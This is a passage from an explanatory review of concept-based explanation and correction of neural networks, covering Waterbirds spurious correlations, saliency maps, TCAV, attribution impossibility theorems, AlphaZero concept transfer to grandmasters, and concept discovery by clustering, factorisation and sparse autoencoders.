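# Human concepts as units for explaining and correcting neural networks

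## What a concept is and what it is compared with

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning research that describes what a trained neural network relies on in terms of properties people can recognise across many inputs, such as "striped", "webbed feet" or "water in the background". Each such property is a concept. The older kind of explanation stays closer to the input and, for a picture, gives every pixel a weight. People also use concepts to correct a network. A person names something the network should stop relying on, and a training procedure tries to remove that reliance. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, and a large part of it concerns birds.

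### A bird classifier that relies on water

A network is trained to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in its training photographs are on water, so the water predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, and the network learns to use the water. When shown a gull in a forest, it outputs "landbird". The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.

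*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) opens its case for correcting models in plain language with this fault. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset designed to produce it. Birds cut from photographs are pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds over bamboo or broadleaf forest.

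A saliency map is one way to report the fault. It is a picture that marks how much each pixel or region of one input contributed to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a simple recipe. Near a given image $I_0$, treat the score $S_c$ for class $c$ as if it were linear:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

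The map's value at a pixel is the largest absolute entry of $w$ among that pixel's colour channels, so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Later methods mark whole regions. In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), such maps mostly highlight the background for an ordinarily trained Waterbirds network, and *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) has examples where the bright region is the water.

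Someone who looks through a few dozen of these maps may well conclude that the network uses water, but that is the viewer's own inference, since the maps only mark places. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, argues that knowing where a network is looking may not explain what it is seeing.

A concept explanation states the fault in a sentence, such as "this network relies on water", preferably with a number attached. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to calculate such a number from the network's activations, the values it computes at an inner layer for a given input. The method uses example pictures to learn a direction in those activations that represents the concept. It then calculates the share of a class's images for which a small shift in that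 direction raises the class score. The result describes the whole class, whereas a saliency map describes a single picture.

The sentence "It relies on water" is more specific than the map, so it can be wrong in more ways. Every land background in Waterbirds is a forest, so a network that responded to tree trunks, or to the colour green, could make much the same mistakes as one that responded to water. A map that highlighted the background would be correct for all of these networks, but the sentence would be correct for only one, even though it would be just as clear for the others. An explanation's clarity is therefore not evidence of its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it describes what the model uses.

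### Three ways to correct the same fault

A person who knows about the water can pass that knowledge on by marking pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, take a mask for each annotated image, with a 1 at every pixel that should not matter, and penalise the network during training when its output is sensitive to those pixels. This pixel-level feedback need not cover every image. On a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel pictures, masks on about 5% of the examples moved the network from one rule to another, and 50 masked examples were enough when every training batch included some of them.

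Instance-level feedback adds a label to each example. On Waterbirds, this means labeling each background "water" or "land", which requires 4,795 extra labels. Lee and colleagues object that annotation on the scale of the original training set is too expensive for anyone who wants to fix a model quickly.

Concept-level feedback is a statement about the concept itself, such as "ignore the water", which the person makes once. In Clarify, the user completes a sentence about the images the model often gets wrong by typing a phrase such as "water background".

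These three levels describe what the person supplies, which can differ from what the training procedure uses. Clarify passes the typed phrase to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and treats every image above a threshold as containing the thing described. This turns the phrase into machine-made instance-level labels. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) instead turns prompts such as "a photo of a bird" into a map over the pixels of each training image, which then steers the classifier's attention. Both methods save human effort by relying on a second model to find a concept such as water, so that model's mistakes carry over into the correction.

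Waterbirds also gives a flattering comparison of the levels. The dataset places birds, cut out along existing outlines, on chosen backgrounds, so perfect background labels and masks are already available. These are convenient for simulating feedback, but they don't show how long a person would need to provide it or how many errors the person would make.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides the fault because the images that expose it are rare. The usual remedy is to split the data by label and background, compute accuracy in each of the four groups, and report the lowest, which is called worst-group accuracy. The counts below are invented.

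| Group | Test images | Correct before correction | Correct after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 690 (98.6%) | 665 (95.0%) |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 30 (75.0%) | 36 (90.0%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 9 (45.0%) | 17 (85.0%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 235 (97.9%) | 226 (94.2%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 964 (96.4%) | 944 (94.4%) |

The correction lowered average accuracy by two points but raised worst-group accuracy from 45% to 85%. The corrected network is the better choice when waterbirds are expected on land.

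The real numbers look similar. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the dataset's training groups as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. If that group was the smallest one, its 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

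The average depends heavily on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues then weight the four accuracies by each group's share of the training set. If the four groups were weighted equally, the uncorrected network in the table would average 79%.

Their experiments also indicate how much instance-level labels can help. They trained a network with a strong penalty on large weights, using a group label for every training image to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. It reached 84.6% accuracy on its worst group and 96.6% on average. With the same penalty but no group labels, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. Concept-level feedback has to be compared with training on instance-level labels as well as with no feedback.

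### Three things called "concept"

So far, "water" has referred to three different things: the word a person uses, with whatever they mean by it; a set of example photographs labelled as with or without water; and a direction in the network's activations, or a single unit, that responds when water is in the picture. Poeta and colleagues note that the literature defines "concept" in very different ways. Their own list also includes clusters of similar samples that a network forms by itself, such as green birds, and characteristic pieces of training images, such as a hooked beak.

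Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, offer notation that keeps the pieces apart. A concept is a function $c$ that gives every possible input $x$ a value between 0 and 1. The network splits into a part $h$ that turns inputs into activations and a part that turns activations into predictions. To detect a concept in the network is to find a function $e$ of the activations such that

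$$e(h(x)) \approx c(x)$$

Nobody can write down $c$ for "water". Researchers have its value only on some labelled pictures, so they check how well the direction matches it on those. The labels can differ from what the word means, and the direction can fail to fit the labels.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrate the second kind of error. For each of 148 objects, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of a standard image network, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected pictures that the classifier wrongly identified as containing the object, such as pictures without a horse that it labelled "horse". They used these mistakes as the positive examples for a second classifier, so none of its training pictures contained the object. It still distinguished pictures with the object from pictures without it 74% of the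 time on average, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing.

The two directions were also close, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction), while the directions for "sink" and "toilet" scored only 0.44. Much of what a "horse" direction picks up is presumably things that tend to appear with horses. A method can therefore do well on the labelled examples without capturing what the word means.

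Other mismatches run in different directions:

- *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tests methods that delete a concept's direction from the activations. After one of them had done so on Waterbirds, the network still used the water background, in one pictured case to classify a waterbird as a landbird. The deletion got rid of a direction and left the dependence on water in place.
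- Any set of pictures yields a direction, including a random one, as Kim and colleagues warn; they repeat the procedure many times and discard directions whose results do not hold steady. Methods that search the activations without labels have a related difficulty. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes their output as concepts that matter to the model but that people cannot necessarily interpret.
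- A direction can match the word and still play no part in the prediction. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, point out that a classifier trained on activations may find a mere correlation that the network itself does not exploit.

### CUB, the dataset with named attributes

Waterbirds has one planted fault and one concept relevant to it. Research that needs many concepts usually uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), the source of the birds in Waterbirds. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Paid online workers answered 28 questions about each photograph, which yields 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour. Workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts. The attributes are concepts in the second sense, labelled examples, and Wah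 and colleagues cautioned that such labels are more open to error and subjectivity than species names.

Most concept research uses a reduced version of CUB with 112 attributes, in which every photograph of a species carries the same labels, chosen by majority vote. A leg colour can therefore be marked as present in a photograph where no legs are visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels agree with the workers' answers on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. It also found that networks trained on the labels can score body, wing and tail attributes from the bird's head. So in the benchmark on which the field most often reports progress, a unit named for a wing attribute can be responding to the head. Caltech warns of a smaller problem, that CUB's test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the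 collection on which many of these networks were first trained.

### From saliency maps to concepts

Recognising images by named attributes is older than the methods discussed here; Wah and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it had recently become popular. Saliency maps for deep image classifiers followed in 2013. Concept methods in the present sense date from about 2017, when Network Dissection matched single units of a network against labelled image regions and Kim and colleagues introduced their concept directions. Correction through explanations is about as old, since Ross and colleagues published their pixel masks in the same year. Later researchers tried to do without the labelled examples. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) traces these attempts from clustering through matrix factorisation to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that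 rewrite activations as a few active units out of many. From 2020, others built concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict the label from those.

Two claims have appeared together in this history, one about reading explanations and the other about writing corrections. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that pixel weights may miss the right level of abstraction, and that people may prefer explanations that match the way they think in concepts. The hypothesis behind Clarify is that people are good at giving feedback in concepts.

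Evidence for concept-level feedback is easily mistaken for evidence for concept explanations, and vice versa. Clarify's users never see a concept explanation. The interface shows them images the model got right beside images it got wrong, and they work out the pattern themselves. If their corrections help, that is evidence for concept-level feedback but not for concept explanations. Kim and colleagues tested what people learn from explanations, and nobody in their experiment corrected a model. Each can also be used without the other. A person might notice the water in a set of saliency maps and then type "water background" as feedback, or see a high concept score for water and then draw masks to correct the model.

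## Arguments for and against concepts as the unit

### The right level of abstraction

The case for concepts starts from how people think. Psychologists have known since Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s that people name things most readily at a middle level, calling an object a chair before they call it furniture or a kitchen chair. People can also hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and a small photograph already has tens of thousands of pixels. Yeh and colleagues draw on related psychology when they describe a concept as a loose grouping of similar examples. Kim and colleagues put the idea in mathematical form. A network's state is a vector in a space $E_m$ whose axes are pixels and activations, people work in a different space $E_h$ whose axes are concepts, and an interpretation is a function from one to the other:

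$$g : E_m \to E_h$$

They expect $g$ to fail in places and to leave out some human concepts altogether.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues, by analogy with words, that explanations of neural networks should aim for a middle level of detail. No language has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, because nobody would get to use it twice. Very general words such as "thing" are rare because they tell a listener so little. Similarly, a full list of a network's operations is exact, but reading it doesn't amount to understanding the network. The statement that AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself, will give up pieces for a better position is easy to grasp but too coarse to help anyone control or trust the program.

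Researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks exactly see abstraction as a defect. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it isn't obvious which level counts as exact (layers, units, code, silicon), and that mapping every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* hasn't been enough for biologists to understand it. This works as an argument against pixel weights and wiring diagrams, but it doesn't establish that people's existing words are at the right level for summarising a network accurately.

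### Where, not what

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) write in their review, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, that saliency techniques "only reveal relevant regions". Suppose one network recognises fire engines by their red paint and another by their outline. Both depend on the same part of the picture, so both saliency maps could highlight the fire engine, and a viewer could not tell which network would fail on a yellow one. A score for the concept "red" would distinguish the two networks. Kim and colleagues computed such scores for widely used image networks and found that red mattered to the class "fire engine".

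Part of this loss comes from how researchers draw the map. Simonyan and colleagues' method keeps only the largest of a pixel's three colour-channel values, and keeping all three would preserve a little information about colour. Shape is harder to recover because it depends on how pixels relate to each other, while the map weights each pixel separately.

Some critics doubt that saliency maps even show where the important object is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) holds that they usually give no information about this. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which maps from networks with random weights resembled maps from trained ones. Hewitt and colleagues see two possible explanations for that result. The first is that the maps really are the same, in which case the methods are at fault and a better one might work. The second, which is the only one that favours concepts,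 is that the maps differ in ways that neither people nor the usual measures can detect, because pixels are an unnatural medium for an explanation.

### From one picture to a class

Kim and colleagues imagine two cat pictures, with the ears highlighted more brightly in one saliency map than in the other, and ask how a viewer could tell from these maps how important ears are to the class "cat". The viewer has to inspect the pictures one at a time and can't choose which features the maps highlight. With a concept score, the user chooses a concept and gets a summary of its importance across the whole class.

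Someone could also add up maps across images. On Waterbirds, they could total the maps' brightness on the background, but they would first have to know which pixels in each image are background, and that is already a concept label. Generality comes from a unit that recurs across images, and a pixel position doesn't recur in any useful sense.

Kim and colleagues' class-wide score also leaves out how strongly a concept affects each image, because it is only the fraction of images on which the effect is positive. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1, while one with a huge positive effect on half the images and a slight negative effect on the rest scores 0.5. They note that a different measure could account for the size of the effect.

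If a concept recurs across images, one statement about it might replace marks on many of them. The original example comes from Kim and colleagues, who examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and its concept score for "mild" was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at the mild grade. This was only one doctor's wish, and their method had no way to carry it out. The example also doesn't show whether people state concepts faster than they mark images, which would require timing them.

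### What the impossibility theorems prove

A mathematical argument against pixel methods comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study methods that divide a model's output among its input features, which for a picture usually means its pixels. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output over a baseline $\mu$, which can be a single all-black image:

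$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. The trouble is already visible in a model with a single feature. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1)-f(0)$. Now take three models that all output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. Near 1, the first is rising, the second is falling and the third is flat. All three get an attribution of 1, because the attribution depends on the gap between the input and the baseline, and the user was asking about the slope at the input. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.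 Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value there is a model that has both, and it follows that for every rule by which a user might read the attributions

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

When testing for spurious features, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip that ignores the model does equally well by these measures.

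The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise-linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy. The bigger limitation is that the bound concerns the worst model in the class, and the methods may work much better on a network trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did no better on the three image datasets, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. However, the image tests asked about single pixels, and people read saliency maps by region. The theorem also covers groups of features, so reading by region doesn't avoid the problem in principle,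 but these experiments don't show how severe the problem is in practice.

Whether the theorem covers concept scores depends on how they are calculated. Kim and colleagues' score multiplies the gradient at an inner layer by the concept vector. It uses no baseline and its values don't add up to the output, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a plain gradient always detects local sensitivity if the changes are small enough, and the proof should carry over to a direction in activations, which amounts to one more axis. But Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps are plain gradients too, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. Yeh and colleagues point out that any attribution method can take concepts as its features. SHAP values for concepts would again be complete and linear, so the theorem would cover them. Because the theorem is about how importance is calculated,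 it gives no reason to prefer concepts over pixels.

The guarantee for gradients is also narrow, because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Asking whether the network would still recognise a gull without the water involves a large change.

Other results concern features that go together:

- *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions if there is one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups can succeed. This favours larger units, though a group of pixels need not be a concept.
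- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked by computer, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others. Concepts are often close to this. In Waterbirds, water goes with webbed feet, so a ranking of concepts is no safer than a ranking of pixels.
- *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that popular methods, gradients included, give weight to variables with no statistical link to the label. For someone auditing a model, that needn't be an error. A network can use such a variable to cancel noise in another one, and then it does rely on it.

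Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a blunter approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Let $\delta$ be the largest change of interest, $\varepsilon$ the smallest response that counts and $L$ a limit on how steeply the model can respond. For one feature, $n$ runs give perfect specificity and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough to reach 92%. For ten watermark pixels that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of runs needed to pass 90% at roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features. If the watermark could instead be faded in and out as a single unit, about five runs would again be enough. This seems a better theoretical argument for concepts than the impossibility theorem, although it requires a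 way to change one concept in a picture and leave everything else alone. This is possible in Waterbirds, where the same bird can be pasted onto another background, but few real datasets allow it.

### Features that people have no word for

A network may rely on something for which no word exists. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their best-known example is a move the Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled commentators, and the idea behind it remains unclear, but AlphaGo won the game. The mismatch also affects concepts that seem shared. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues warn that the familiar name encourages people to assume the unit responds to sentiment as they understand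 it.

One missing concept can ruin an explanation. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that reports whether an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no features are present. Someone who knows all $m$ features can predict every output, but can only guess if one is missing. Explanations of real networks presumably lose accuracy more gradually, but a list of familiar concepts doesn't show what it leaves out. Missing concepts also limit correction, since a user can't type "ignore the water" without having the concept of water.

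Human concepts and those of neural networks still overlap a great deal, at least in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that simple models could predict the values of many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games. Optimists expect further progress to close the remaining gap, while Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen it.

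Their own proposal is to add new words to a language model's vocabulary. They train only the numbers that represent each new word, using pairs of better and worse responses. In one test they asked Gemma, a Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. It guessed 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses would include the right number only about 20% of the time. When the prompt included a new word trained to mean "varied", the guesses spread out and the success rate rose sharply. Another new word stood for response quality as scored by Gemma itself. When asked for "extremely good" answers in that sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. These are small demonstrations, and the researchers could have described each target in ordinary English beforehand, so the tests don't show a person learning an alien concept.

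### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts that AlphaZero seemed to have and people seemed to lack, then taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it judged to be worse. A concept, for them, is a vector $v$ in the activations, and they looked for a sparse one that scored higher all along the preferred line:

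$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, respectively. For concepts that a good plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. The method uses no human labels.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so they went through two filters. The first kept concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, and removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept vectors that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

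Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
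| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because with eight rises and two falls, an ordinary standard error over 13 concepts is at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the estimate is much less precise than reported.

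It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have started to look for stranger moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they ran a control in which it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved less, but they ran no such control with the grandmasters. A third group of puzzles, drawn from concepts the players hadn't studied, would have helped to show whether they had learned the specific concepts or just to look for stranger moves.

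On the favourable reading, people can narrow the vocabulary gap without new vocabulary. Nobody gave the grandmasters names for the concepts they were learning, and Schut and colleagues struggle to name them, describing one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". One player, whose score on another concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, called its central idea useful but "not natural". But the four grandmasters are among the strongest players alive, and they could test an idea for themselves by playing it out. A radiologist who sees an unfamiliar feature and cannot replay the case is in a worse position, and so is anyone who wants to use such a concept to correct a model.

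### Tacit knowledge, vague words and curved concepts

Like the grandmasters, experts often recognise things they can't name. These things can still serve as concepts, because Kim and colleagues define concepts by examples rather than words. In one case, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. A dermatologist could therefore collect images that share a certain look without naming it, but the result would be harder to check. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' "horse" direction was suspicious because everyone knows what a horse is, whereas only the dermatologist could notice a similar error in an unnamed look.

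Examples help less with words that are vague or tied to a culture. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid* (roughly, sociable cosiness) and the Korean *jeong* (an affection that grows over time), neither of which has an English equivalent. Two annotators who disagree about what is cosy will choose different pictures, so their disagreement carries over into the dataset. The pictures can also introduce unintended associations. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from photographs labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. They reasonably present this as a way to expose bias in the examples, but a user who trusted the label would mistake a fact about clothing for a fact about executives. The best defence is to let each group of users supply its own examples and to state whose concept it is.

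The last objection is that a concept may not correspond to a straight direction in the activations. Kim and colleagues assume that it does, and so do Schut and colleagues, who accept that they may miss concepts of other shapes. The assumption has worked surprisingly often, but the case for concepts doesn't depend on it. In Kůr and colleagues' notation, the detector $e$ can be any function of the activations, and Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues list alternatives to directions that include clusters and curved regions. They also note that a more flexible detector is harder to interpret. It is harder to trust as well, because a detector that is flexible enough can compute "water" from activations that the network never combines in that way.

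## Computing concept explanations for a trained network

However a network's activations represent a concept, explaining a prediction with it requires finding the concept there and then determining whether the prediction depends on it. Some methods do one of these tasks well and the other poorly.

### TCAV step by step

Kim and colleagues named their method TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It works on a finished network and leaves the weights alone. To find out whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes, an analyst does the following:

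1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $f_l(x)$ at one layer $l$.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary (its normal), scaled to length 1 and pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector $v$.
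4. For each zebra picture $x$, calculate the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations and take its dot product with $v$. If $h_k$ stands for the rest of the network, which turns activations into the score for class $k$, this is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and there are three zebra pictures.

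| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

A small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for A and C and lowers it for B, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

The analyst has to choose the layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers can separate colours throughout an image network, but separate objects and people better in later layers. But TCAV scores become crude near the output. If everything above the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so all the dot products have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1.

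Random pictures are also easy to tell apart from pictures of a concept. The vectors for related concepts such as stripes and dots often point in similar directions, so a high score for stripes may partly reflect patterns in general. To distinguish related concepts, Kim and colleagues replaced the random pictures with pictures of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes when testing for stripes. They also used TCAV to look for social bias, and found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network that had not been trained to recognise gender.

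### The test against random concepts

Even a random set of pictures yields a concept vector, and therefore a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, contrasting the concept with a different set of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer of GoogleNet, this test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

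In the test as Yeh and colleagues describe it, the analyst also runs the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, and the scores for "striped" must differ significantly from the scores for these random concepts. The comparison is useful because a random vector can easily get an extreme score. If the gradients for a class all point roughly the same way, most vectors that point with them will score close to 1 and most that point against them will score close to 0, so a single high score is weak evidence unless it recurs.

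Passing the test is still weak evidence. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 passes easily. All 500 runs also use the same concept pictures. If most of the striped things in those pictures stand on grass, the vector will contain some grass in every run, and the test cannot detect this. Scores that pass can also be unstable when the analyst starts again with new pictures.

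### Concepts without a straight boundary

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that a network's activations need not be arranged this way, because nobody trained the network on the concept. Their example is a network that sorts tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose it places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, which is all the final layer needs, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

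One method replaces the linear classifier with one that classifies a point by how close it lies to the examples with and without the concept. This represents the concept as a region, which may have several separate parts. The region has no single direction along which to take a gradient, so the method uses a new score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

The region classifiers recognised concepts in new pictures substantially more accurately than linear ones, especially in the later layers. The new scores also matched the concept labels better. On CUB, they had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of each species' photographs that show an attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAV reports some false associations, such as yellow wings for American crows, and misses some real ones.

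This comparison favours the region score because that score estimates how often a concept is present in a class, such as how often crows have yellow wings. TCAV was designed to estimate whether more yellow would raise the network's "crow" score. If a Waterbirds network still detected water but, after a successful correction, no longer used it to choose the label, most waterbirds in the training set would still fall inside the water region, and the region score would stay high. Regions are a better way to find a concept, but the region score doesn't show whether the prediction depends on it.

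### Clustering image patches

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has chosen in advance. Other methods first search the activations for recurring patterns, which are named afterwards. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) lists clustering and matrix factorisation as the two prominent families of these methods.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced the clustering method ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). They take 50 images of a class and cut each into 15 large, 50 medium and 80 small segments, 7,250 in total. They enlarge each segment, fill the space around it with grey, and run it through the network. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. They keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group, drop groups that come from only a few images, and compute a TCAV score for each remaining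 group.

For the class "basketball", the most important group consisted of players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. No one had to suspect beforehand that jerseys mattered. They also tested whether the pieces alone were enough for classification by pasting pieces from a class's four most important groups at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly.

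### Factorising activations

ACE puts each image piece into a single group, even if the piece contains both a saw blade and a tree trunk. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating each piece as a mixture of concepts. It also uses plain rectangular crops, because the grey filling around ACE's segments can affect the activations. The crops come from all the images the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network's behaviour.

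They arrange the activations of $n$ crops in a matrix $A$ with one row per crop, then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

The columns of $W$ are concept vectors, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If two concept vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a crop with one unit of the first and half a unit of the second has activations (2, 1.5, 1.5). Amounts can't be negative, so a crop is always a sum of parts, with no part cancelling another. The solution is generally not unique, so another run may divide the same activations into somewhat different parts.

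Some of the resulting concepts mix several simpler ones. For each of these, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeat the factorisation on their activations at an earlier layer, where the simpler concepts may still be separate.

To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and record how the output changes. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were held fixed. For an output equal to $3M_1 + M_2$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the random numbers for two concepts, the indices are 90% and 10%. Unlike a TCAV score, the index reflects the size of the effect and covers changes larger than a tiny step. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the output fell faster with the Sobol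 ranking than with TCAV's. But that test reduces concept amounts in much the same way as the index calculation does, so part of the advantage comes from this similarity.

### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation as CRAFT uses it handles one class at a time and finds a small number of concepts. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on activations from many kinds of input and give it more units than the layer itself has. For a vector of activations $a$, it computes unit values $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

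$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d$$
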